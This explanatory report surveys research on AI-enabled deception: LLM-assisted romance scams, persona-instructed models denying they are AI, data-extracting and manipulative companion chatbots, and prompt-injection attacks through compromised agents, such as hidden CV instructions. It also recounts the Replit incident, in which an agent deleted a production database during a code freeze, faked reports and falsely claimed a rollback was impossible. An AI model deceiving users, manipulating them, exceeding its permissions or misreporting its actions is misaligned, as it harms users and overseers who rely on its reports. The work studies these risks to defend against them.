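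Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, meaning that participants reinterpreted oddities they had explained away at the time. That is probably part of the explanation, but hindsight could only help them choose correctly if the two partners had really behaved differently. Participants apparently had enough evidence to recognise the AI but no reason to seriously consider that one partner might be an AI, since the researchers had told them they would be talking to two people.

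Even when people know that one of their two partners is a machine, they can't always tell which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to hold two five-minute text conversations, one with a human and one with an AI, and then say which was the human. People picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona, and 36% of the time when it didn't. The participants in the week-long trial had far more conversation to judge from, which may be why they did so much better. A romance-scam victim also has weeks of conversation to judge from, but nobody tells the victim that the other person might be a machine.

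People who suspect a fake often ask for a video call. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam workers already swap faces during short "verification" calls. In autumn 2026 the company Tavus announced Griffin, a video avatar that it presents as the first AI product people cannot tell from a real person in a live video conversation. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts that some human-like behaviour in AI may be useful, but can think of no legitimate use that requires an avatar to be indistinguishable from a person. He expects scammers to benefit greatly from such products, especially when they target older people.

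As imitations improve, looking and sounding human becomes weaker evidence that someone is human. Checks that rely on something outside the conversation are more reliable. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), advised people who receive fake texts demanding unpaid road tolls to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they already know is real. This works whether a human or a machine wrote the message. The advice is harder to follow in a romance scam, because the victim met the supposed partner online and may have no independent way to reach them.

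### Why existing safeguards miss these conversations

AI companies generally intend their models to say they are AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues tested this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were instructed to maintain a human persona. They gave each model five questions or challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently. But a victim can't tell which model a scammer is using or what instructions it has, so a denial is very weak evidence that they are talking to a human. People who are already committing fraud are also unlikely to obey a law that requires disclosure.

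The researchers also tested three moderation tools, which developers use to scan text for harmful content. Because they could not ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies, they used a language model to write 250 seven-day conversations that covered the first two stages of a scam. Experts in these scams reviewed a sample for realism. None of the tools correctly detected any of the scams. OpenAI's tool flagged about 19% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

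The tools from OpenAI and Google mainly look for abusive language. They also flagged none of the conversations from tax and online-shopping scams, so their failure on romance scams is unsurprising. The result for Meta's Llama Guard 3 is more informative because it flagged 97.6% of conversations from tax scams, where the fraudster threatens the victim and demands quick action. The early stages of a romance scam contain no such threats or demands. Each message is kind when read alone, and a filter can't usefully block kind messages.

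Gressel and colleagues suggest software that monitors a whole relationship for patterns such as unusually fast intimacy followed by talk of money. This makes more sense than checking single messages, but the software would have to read private conversations for weeks, and the researchers have not measured how often it would flag genuine couples. It could also miss the investment pitch if a human specialist takes over and makes it in another app.

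### How much romance fraud involves AI?

Official figures give a sense of the scale of romance fraud but a poor idea of how much of it involves AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 23,159 complaints about confidence and romance fraud made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $929 million. People aged 60 or over lost $584 million of that.

Only 626 of those complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million, about 2% of the total. The category also includes calls in which a scammer imitates the voice of a relative in distress, so some of the 626 did not involve romance.

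The true share is almost certainly higher, because victims can only report AI if they notice it. The FBI makes the same point about investment fraud, where complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million out of more than $8 billion. If a scam worker pastes in a reply from ChatGPT, the victim sees an ordinary message and has no reason to mention AI. But complaints can't show how much higher the share is, and a victim who mentions AI may be mistaken. The FBI's tables for older victims have no AI count for 2023 or 2024, so they don't show a trend yet.

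The $929 million probably excludes much of the romance-baiting that Gressel and colleagues studied, because the FBI counts cryptocurrency investment scams as investment fraud, even though many begin on dating apps or social media. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025, more than to any other kind of fraud.

The FTC, which keeps a separate count, received more than a million reports of imposter scams of all kinds in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. A copy of its announcement in the Hays Post (2026) lists romance scam losses of "$1.48 million", up 22%. That figure must be a typo for $1.48 billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites FTC data showing losses of $1.16 billion in the first nine months alone. The FTC's and FBI's totals can't simply be added together, because the FTC's database includes reports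 from other government agencies.

Losses in the nine-month data are also uneven. They average about $21,000 per report, but the median loss in the third quarter was only $2,218. Most victims lose a few thousand dollars or less, while a small number lose far more. Scam workers now drop people with little money because they aren't worth weeks of conversation. If software made those conversations almost free, scammers would have less reason to leave these people alone.

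All of these totals are too low. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official says that reported losses are just a fraction of actual losses because many victims never report them.

*Romance scams surged again last year* (Consumer Affairs Victoria, 2026) reports that romance-scam losses across Australia fell from A$34.3 million in 2023 to A$23.6 million in 2024, then passed the 2024 total by September 2025. AI does not necessarily explain the rise. Losses fell in 2024 even though, according to the insiders, language models became the main tool for writing scam messages that year. Whatever reduced losses in 2024 outweighed any advantage that scammers gained from AI.

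### People who confide in a known machine

Romance-scam victims mistakenly believe they are talking to an honest human, but the participants in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) knew they were talking to a machine. The 502 participants had all used chatbots before, and each chatted with one of 12 chatbots on any topic. They learned only afterwards that the study was about how much they would reveal.

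The 12 chatbots combined three language models with four sets of standing instructions:

- The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect information.
- The direct chatbot asked openly for personal details.
- The helpful chatbot answered the user's question first and then asked for personal details.
- The sympathetic chatbot did the same, but it also offered emotional support, told stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

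People revealed far more to all three data-collecting chatbots than to the ordinary one, up to 12.5 times more according to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025). The multiple is so large partly because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details, so most people gave it almost none. The figure mainly shows that people tend to answer when a chatbot asks. When an optional form offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details, only 24% of people gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the data-collecting chatbots.

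People revealed significantly more to the direct and helpful chatbots than to the sympathetic one, although all three asked for information about equally often. But people saw the sympathetic chatbot as less of a privacy risk than the other two, and nobody who used it reported discomfort. Discomfort came up in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot, and one participant felt "like I was being interrogated".

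People also lied less to the sympathetic chatbot. The researchers checked some participants' answers to the chatbots against their recruitment records and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot and only four to the sympathetic one.

The best approach depends on what the attacker wants, although Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic one the clear winner. The direct approach worked better for collecting as many details as possible in one conversation. Sympathy would be more useful to an attacker who needs accurate details and wants the victim to come back. Participants trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, which fits the other evidence that a warm manner does little to increase trust. The sympathetic manner seems to have let the chatbot ask personal questions without losing the trust people already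 had.

The experiment probably overstates how readily people give up their most sensitive information. Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. They were also paid volunteers who may reasonably have expected the researchers to protect their data. However, the attack would be easy to carry out. The researchers built their chatbots by changing only the standing instructions, and several public platforms let anyone publish a chatbot with their own instructions. Users normally can't read those instructions, so they can't tell whether a friendly question is meant to benefit them or the operator.

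### Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion app companies can legally profit from users' attachment. They earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the proportion was higher in longer conversations.

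The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, each after a short conversation, and judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something interesting the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

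A language model played the users and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although they are called "real farewells" in the paper's summary. The apps were real, so the replies are good evidence of how the products behaved. But the definition of manipulation was broad enough to cover replies such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without any bad intention.

The audit also can't show that the companies planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, which on Character.ai, for example, are made by users. A model playing a clingy character may produce clingy goodbyes even if the company never instructed it to keep people online. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies, so a company that leaves them in place is at least tolerating behavior that benefits it.

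The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 people said goodbye to a chatbot, which replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep talking. People who received the neutral farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. Those who received a message saying the chatbot wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Messages saying the chatbot needed the user kept people for about 42 seconds.

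Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" message worked, and anger led some people to write back. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, and affection doesn't seem to explain it either. When people kept talking after a manipulative farewell, they replied politely in about 43% of conversations and said again that they were leaving in 75%. After a chatbot metaphorically grabbed one person's arm, the person offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

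De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, but the strongest tactic gained about 80 seconds, and nobody lost money or revealed a secret. Participants had also used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, which the researchers suggest is too short for guilt to develop. Guilt may well matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app, some users reported something like grief.

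An extra minute in an app is hardly a security problem if the test is whether a mistaken belief helps an attacker or defeats a safeguard. It could become one if an operator used the same appeals to obtain payments or personal information, and records of emotional blackmail in Replika's messages suggest this can happen. Such appeals carry a commercial risk, since manipulative farewells in the researchers' final experiment made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it. That risk might restrain a company that wants long-term customers, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster who needs only one payment.

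### When belief in an AI's feelings leads an insider to disclose

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared the company's conversational system LaMDA sentient. He had been testing it for discriminatory and hateful output, and he came to regard it as a person. He presented his case to Google's executives, who rejected it, and he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. He then published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, and Google dismissed him in July for violating its employment and data security policies.

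The transcript is poor evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model trained to produce plausible replies is likely to agree. Lemoine and a collaborator had also combined several sessions into one transcript and edited their own questions for readability.

Lemoine published the transcript after Google had put him on leave. Suspending an employee does not let a security team retrieve what the employee has already copied. The damage seems to have been limited, because he released conversations and not the model's code or trained parameters. He would have had little reason to publish the conversations if he had not believed LaMDA was a person, although he was also in dispute with Google over what he saw as religious discrimination.

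This case doesn't show that people who care about AI welfare are unreasonable or a threat to their employers. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of it. If the paper is right, ignoring the question could mean mistreating very large numbers of beings. People could also make the opposite mistake and make sacrifices for software that feels nothing. A person can reasonably take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously and still find a chatbot's own statements about its feelings unconvincing.

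People can care about a system without trusting it, just as they can care about the welfare of farm animals without relying on the animals' judgment. An employee could believe that an AI agent might suffer, argue through company channels for it to be treated better, and still refuse to give it a password. Lemoine's breach was releasing confidential material, which employees have also done for many other moral causes.

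There is very little evidence on insider risk. Lemoine's case shows that belief in an AI's sentience can contribute to a disclosure, but one case can't show how often this happens. It also predates ChatGPT. Far more employees now use fluent models every day, which gives such beliefs more chances to form, but familiarity may also make people harder to impress.

No outsider manipulated Lemoine, either. In a more serious, deliberate attack, someone who gained control of an agent's output could have it plead with a sympathetic employee to copy its files or keep a secret. This attack is still hypothetical, and its success would depend on whether employees noticed that someone else had taken control of the agent.

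## Do people notice when an agent they rely on has been turned against them?

An attacker who controls an agent's output may only need the user to give the agent a job and accept the result. The user doesn't have to feel anything for the agent. In the largest experiment on such attacks, people rarely noticed anything wrong, though the study's headline figure is less reliable than it looks.

### How an attacker reaches the user through the agent

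Suppose a manager asks an AI hiring assistant to pick the best of 40 applicants. One CV contains a hidden instruction to rank that applicant first. The manager can't see the instruction on the page, but the agent reads it, ranks the applicant first and writes a fluent explanation of the applicant's strengths. The manager reads the explanation, glances at the CV, sees nothing odd and arranges an interview. This is an example of agent-mediated deception. Other such attacks work through information the agent has stored from earlier tasks, or through the tools it uses.

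*Are You Sure?* argues that such attacks are harder to spot than a fraudulent email. Many people have learned to ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but someone who has given an agent a task has already decided to rely on it and mainly wants to know whether the task is finished. The false claim also arrives as part of work the user requested, so there may be no strange sender or link to raise suspicion.

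This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. To do so, they would have had to deliver the same false claim to some people by email and to others through an agent. Many people fall for fraudulent emails too, so the difference might be small.

### An experiment with corrupted agents

The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. About 70% were under 35, 89% had a university degree, and 87% used language models frequently or every day. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an agent's help. The researchers expected the three tasks to take 20 to 25 minutes in total.

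Every task used a compromised agent. One agent favoured a job candidate because of hidden text in a CV. Another exaggerated a patient's depression score in a medical report, and a third recommended a malicious software package. A secretarial agent copied details of the user's heart surgery into a flight booking. An email agent sent personal information to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. The mildest attack only added an odd spelling to a cover letter.

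Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Some saw one notice at the start. Others saw a reminder next to every reply. The rest got an alert when the agent produced suspicious output and had to acknowledge it before continuing. The researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" and, if so, what it was. The table shows how often they noticed something.

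| Warning | All participants | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer could correctly describe the attack. The rate was 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

The paper presents these figures as percentages of participants, but they are consistent only with percentages of tasks. For example, 8.6% matches 47 of the notice group's 549 completed tasks, but it doesn't match any whole number of the group's 183 members. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one task, while the other 72% worked with three corrupted agents and reported nothing.

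### Six ways of missing an attack

The researchers used participants' comments to identify six patterns of failure:

- In task-focused tunnelling, people concentrate so hard on the task that they have no attention left for security. Only 24% of those who got the one-time notice confirmed that they had seen it.
- In partial verification, they check the first few results and trust the rest if those look right.
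- In utility override, they recognise a security risk but accept it because the agent saves them so much work.
- In transparency preference, they take a warning as a sign that the system is well run, and trust it more.
- In algorithmic adherence, they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- In vigilance degradation, good experiences make them check less. One teacher used to think that AI output needed double or triple checking, "but this was just fine".

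The researchers say these patterns reinforce each other, as people discover how useful an agent is, check it less, and eventually hand over their judgment entirely. That may well happen over months of use, but the researchers based this account on comments from different people after a single short session, and did not observe anyone going through the whole sequence.

The researchers also describe a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of those tasks. But the published questionnaire for the cover-letter task describes the attack before asking how severe it is. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the high rating shows how severe people thought the attack was once they knew about it, and isn't evidence that they were aware of the danger while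 they worked.

None of the six patterns requires anyone to see a mind in the agent. One participant praised AI because it "doesn't rely on a human being". Most of the patterns look like automation bias, and people might have missed the same errors in the output of a plain program. The experiment did not compare the agent with a plain program or measure whether participants saw a mind in the agent, so it can't show that seeing one made anyone easier to deceive.

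### Are experts worse at noticing?

IT professionals noticed less than everyone else under all three warnings. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but forget to question how the agent produced it.

The evidence for a paradox, in which IT professionals notice less often than everyone else, is weak. The paper reports no significance test for this gap. Its percentages imply that IT professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and everyone else in 84 of 552 (15.2%). In a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Even this result overstates the evidence, because the test treats three answers from one person as answers from three people.

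The researchers emphasise two coding tasks. In one, none of the IT professionals noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the "general users". In the other, 9.1% of the IT professionals noticed the attack on a code review, compared with 13.5% of the general users. But the researchers intended these tasks for people who either worked in IT or had more than three years of coding experience, so many of the general users in this comparison were probably experienced programmers.

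The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education (p = 0.003). But this test also seems to treat each task as a separate person, and an advanced degree in one subject doesn't make someone an expert in reviewing travel bookings. The safest conclusion is that technical expertise gave people no visible protection, which is already a problem for a company that relies on its specialists to catch a corrupted agent.

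Self-confidence didn't help either. About three-quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems in AI output. The more confident participants noticed something in 8.0% of tasks and the less confident in 8.9%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.92). Asking people how good they are at spotting AI errors is therefore a poor way for a manager to choose reviewers.

Past trouble with AI was a better sign of who would notice. People who had experienced or heard of problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for those who had not. In one analysis, people who noticed an attack had started with less trust in AI, while in another, initial trust made no difference. People who distrusted the agent's output in a task noticed something far more often (23% against 7%), but they rated their trust after finishing the task,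 so noticing an error could have caused the distrust.

### What the warnings changed

People noticed a compromised agent more often with the reminder or the alert than with the one-time notice. It is less clear that the alert, which interrupts people, works better than the reminder. People noticed in 45 of 180 tasks with the alert and 36 of 180 with the reminder, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the two worked equally well.

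The alert's effect depended on the task. Compared with the notice, it raised the rate of noticing from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but from 7.9% to 15% for travel fares and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The researchers think this is because some errors are much easier to check. An odd spelling is visible on the page, but a traveller would have to look up a rival company's fare to discover that the agent had inflated it. Each of the alert figures seems to be based on only about 20 people, so the percentages are imprecise.

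Many people who missed the attack said they trusted AI more by the end, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". If warnings have this effect generally, someone who ignores a warning and suffers no obvious harm may be even easier to deceive next time.

The warnings may not be the cause. These participants had just finished three tasks that seemed to go well, which could raise anyone's trust. Those who missed an attack despite an alert may also have been more trusting to begin with, since the alert helped some of the others notice the attack.

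### What is wrong with the 8.6% figure

The main problem is that no participants used an honest agent for comparison. Some people will say they noticed something unusual even when nothing is wrong, and the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. The 8.6% result could mean that a few people really did notice, but if 8% would have given one of those answers about an honest agent, participants detected almost nothing.

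The missing comparison also affects the results for warnings. An alert in the middle of a task is a strong hint that something is wrong, and people who have seen one may be readier to answer "yes" or "unsure" later, even if it was a false alarm. The correct descriptions are better evidence, because people can't easily describe an attack by guessing. Of the tasks in which people noticed something, they described the attack correctly in about a third of those with the notice and about two-thirds of those with the alert. The alert therefore seems to have improved people's understanding, unless its wording gave the answer away.

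The reported group sizes also conflict. According to the paper's text, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables show 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages fit the tables. If the tables are right, the groups were very unequal for random assignment, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the assignment wasn't random, some of the apparent effect of the warnings could come from differences between the people in each group.

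Some participants had little chance of noticing the attack. The email agent deleted the messages that would have exposed it, so even a careful user might have found nothing to report. That attack was harder to notice than a strange word in a letter. Participants also had no job, money or patient at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, they weren't rushing to meet a boss's deadline or tired from approving invoices all day, which could have made them less careful.

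### Experiments with comparison groups

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment, but several have run related ones with the comparisons it lacked. The largest, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), randomly marked a fifth of its books as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one using either a search engine or a chatbot. In this setup, the company running the chatbot, rather than an outside attacker, would be working against the user.

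When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed the bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning did not significantly change people's choices, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

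This experiment also gives a rough idea of how often people report a problem that they can't identify. The published figures imply that about 12% of the people who used the search engine reported bias. Only 24% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored, barely better than the 20% they would have got by guessing. Shopping for a book isn't the same as reviewing a CV, and the two teams asked different questions. Still, if about one person in eight reports bias without being able to identify it, much of the 8.6% could be guesswork.

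Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested a case closer to the hiring assistant. Their 528 participants chose three of five candidates for a job, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they picked the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. Experience of hiring or of using AI made no difference, which is consistent with the finding that expertise doesn't protect people. Some participants were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

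The candidates in that experiment were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation, and the bias was visible only across several recommendations. A manager might resist more if an agent recommended someone plainly unsuitable. Still, the experiment shows that a distorted ranking can change who gets an interview even when a person makes the final choice.

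People can also avoid harm without noticing the trick. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people completed some tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, and watched recordings of an OpenAI browsing agent doing others. They could stop the agent if they disagreed with it. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows that with supervision people avoided the trick more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two.

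Yet people who watched the agent reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than people who worked alone. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." They still avoided more tricks, because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. With 22 participants, the rates for individual tasks are very uncertain. The difference between noticing a trick and avoiding it matters for *Are You Sure?*, whose main results are about what people noticed. Some participants may have rejected a bad recommendation without suspecting an attack, and the percentages in the table would not count them.

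### What happens in real recruitment

Recruiters' accounts suggest that many of them would not notice if a hiring agent had been corrupted. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States. Most felt fully in control of hiring, but many rarely checked what their AI tools produced. One used an agent to screen applicants and moved the 15% it approved to the next stage "almost blindly". Another pasted AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

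The recruiter who relied on the screening agent still felt in control because "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do". Hidden text in a CV makes this assumption false. Several of the recruiters were suspicious of applicants, and some treated a CV that matched the job description too well as a warning sign, but they don't seem to have suspected the tool that read the applications. This fits the argument that people are less wary of an agent they have given a task, although interviews with 22 volunteers can't show how common the attitude is. The interviews contain no evidence that anyone had attacked these recruiters' tools.

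Some job applicants do try to influence AI screening by hiding text in their CVs. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, as containing such text. Manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were mistakes, though the detection software may also have missed some cases.

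More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, experience or keywords, but no commands. Applicants were already doing this in 2019 to get past ordinary keyword searches. About 140 of the CVs seem to have contained instructions to an AI, such as an order to ignore previous instructions and recommend the applicant. The attack in the opening example therefore does happen, but only in roughly one CV in 1,400. In the data that goes back furthest, the share of CVs with any hidden text peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more afraid of getting caught.

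Companies' estimates of how many CVs contain hidden text vary. In The Independent, the staffing company ManpowerGroup reports finding it in about 10% of the CVs scanned by its new AI system, but says the share of all CVs is probably in the single digits. The hiring platform Greenhouse puts the figure at 1%. The companies may be counting different things, and their applicants differ.

Some people do notice. In The New York Times' *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a British recruiter describes spotting white type at the bottom of a CV and phoning the candidate, who was a little apologetic and laughed about it. Srivastava (2026) reports in *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* that Paul Lee, chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of hidden text in an application for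 a legal and compliance job.

News reports can only cover the attempts that somebody caught, so they don't show how many others succeeded. The hireEZ data shows how many applicants hid text, but not whether recruiters noticed or whether the text helped anyone get an interview. An employer could find out by scanning the CVs of everyone it interviewed in the past year for hidden text and asking the recruiters which ones they had suspected.

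## Can an agent's account of its own actions be taken as evidence?

When an agent does something unexpected, people tend to ask it what happened. It usually replies within seconds, in the first person, and often apologizes. The reply may be accurate, but an agent can produce an equally convincing false one, so investigators need to check it against other records.

### Why an agent's explanation sounds like testimony

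A colleague who explains a mistake was normally present when it happened and remembers some of it. A confession is stronger evidence because it usually has bad consequences for the person who makes it. An accountant who admits to deleting the wrong file risks a reprimand, so a manager can assume the admission is probably true. A sincere apology is also some evidence about future behavior, because people who regret a mistake tend to take more care afterwards.

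An agent's confession lacks this support, because the agent faces no such penalty and an apology doesn't change the model that produced it. The apology may influence later steps in the same conversation, but a new session starts without it unless the software has saved it.

AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* criticises people, including journalists, who treat a chatbot's apology as a sign that it has reflected on its past and will behave differently. To demonstrate the problem, the author asked ChatGPT to revisit advice it had never given, that a startup should hire a giraffe as chief executive. Any explanation or apology for that advice would have to be invented.

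### How an agent generates its account

Suppose a user types "Why did you delete the database?" The software around the model sends it the question and whatever it has kept of the earlier conversation, and the model generates a likely reply. If the earlier text includes the delete command and its result, the reply may describe both correctly. If it doesn't, the model can still produce a reply that reads just as well, because its training data contains many human explanations of mistakes. In both cases, the stated reasons may not match the computation that led to the command.

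An investigator may therefore have three quite different kinds of text about the same event.

- A log is a record that ordinary software writes as events happen. It can show which command ran, when, and with what result. Dykstra points out that a log is evidence of recorded events and not of "intent, justification, or omitted context". It is also only as reliable as its protection, since an agent with permission to edit the log could change it.
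- Written reasoning is text in which many models work through a problem before they answer or act. Because it comes before the action, it can't be an excuse made up afterwards, and it can affect what the model does next. But it may leave out things that influenced the action.
- A later explanation is a reply to someone's question, and the wording of the question helps to shape it. It can suggest where to look, but on its own it doesn't establish what happened.

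Some of an agent's output looks like a log but is closer to an explanation. In one of Dykstra's examples, a coding agent writes a security fix and then the tests for it. Passing tests are evidence about the behaviour they cover, but the agent chose what they would cover. A report that all the tests passed is even weaker evidence if the agent wrote the report and nobody ran the tests independently.

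### The Replit incident

Replit runs an online service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, tried the service and posted about it on social media. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that on 17 July Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that it had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and "lying" about a software test.

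Then he found his database empty. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system.

The agent's account changed during the conversation. Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025) quotes an early message suggesting that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". The agent later wrote that it had broken a written instruction to make no changes without permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that, when pushed, it also wrote that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment".

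Lemkin also asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version. The agent replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But on 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked.

Taken apart, the agent's account contains claims of very different quality:

| Claim in the agent's account | What could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
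| It deleted the data without permission | Command log and written instructions | Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| It "panicked" when database queries came back empty | A log could show the empty results but not the panic | Impossible to verify |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Dates of the project | Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days |
| A rollback was impossible | Trying one | False |

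The nine days come from a Fast Company interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. "Months of work" could conceivably refer to earlier effort that went into the data, but it reads more like a phrase that suits a dramatic apology. The confession was right about the deletion, which may have made the false claim about recovery more believable.

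The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* suggests that Lemkin should have read the documentation, which explained that a rollback also reverses "any database changes". This is a little harsh, because the same passage describes a rollback as affecting the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost what he and Replit both called the production (live) database. A careful reader could have been unsure whether a rollback would restore it, though trying one would have shown whether it did. On 23 July, Hackaday repeated the false claim that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, four days after Lemkin had corrected it.

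Anthropomorphism may not explain the whole episode. Lemkin did ask the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100 and, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, to write an apology letter to Replit's support team. But he also wrote that he understood Replit was a tool, and he had accused it of lying before he accepted its claim about the rollback. He might have believed a plain error message that read "rollback unavailable" just as readily. He told Fortune that he would now challenge a statement like that.

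The agent's remorse did not predict its later behaviour. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that it had broken another code freeze seconds after he posted that freezes were impossible to enforce.

The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell how far his questions shaped the agent's answers. They also can't tell why the agent produced the false claim about recovery. Lemkin thought it had either made the claim up or lacked information about the rollback feature. The second explanation doesn't require any intent to deceive.

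### What an investigator loses by asking first

Suppose an engineer finds a customer table empty on Monday. An agent had access to it over the weekend, so the engineer asks the agent, "Why did you delete the customer table?" Asking this can go wrong in several ways.

1. The question has supplied an answer. The model's input now states that the agent deleted the table, and a confession may simply continue from that. The engineer can't tell whether the reply contains new information or repeats the accusation.
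2. The reply narrows the search. Once the agent has "confessed", the engineer may not look for a faulty script, a colleague's mistake or an intruder who used the agent's password.
3. The reply offers the wrong kind of cause. "I panicked" suggests that the agent needs sterner instructions. Lemkin had already told Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters not to do something it then did. After the incident, Masad announced that Replit was separating development databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Those changes limit what an agent can damage, whatever led it to run the command.
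4. Recovery may start late. If the reply states that the backups are gone, the engineer may not try them. Meanwhile, new data may overwrite the old, or the backups may expire.
5. The evidence may change. An agent that still has access to its tools might respond by recreating the table or deleting temporary files. The first answer also stays in the conversation, where it can influence every later one.
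6. An attacker may have shaped the answer. Text from a prompt injection could still be in the agent's input when the engineer asks what happened.

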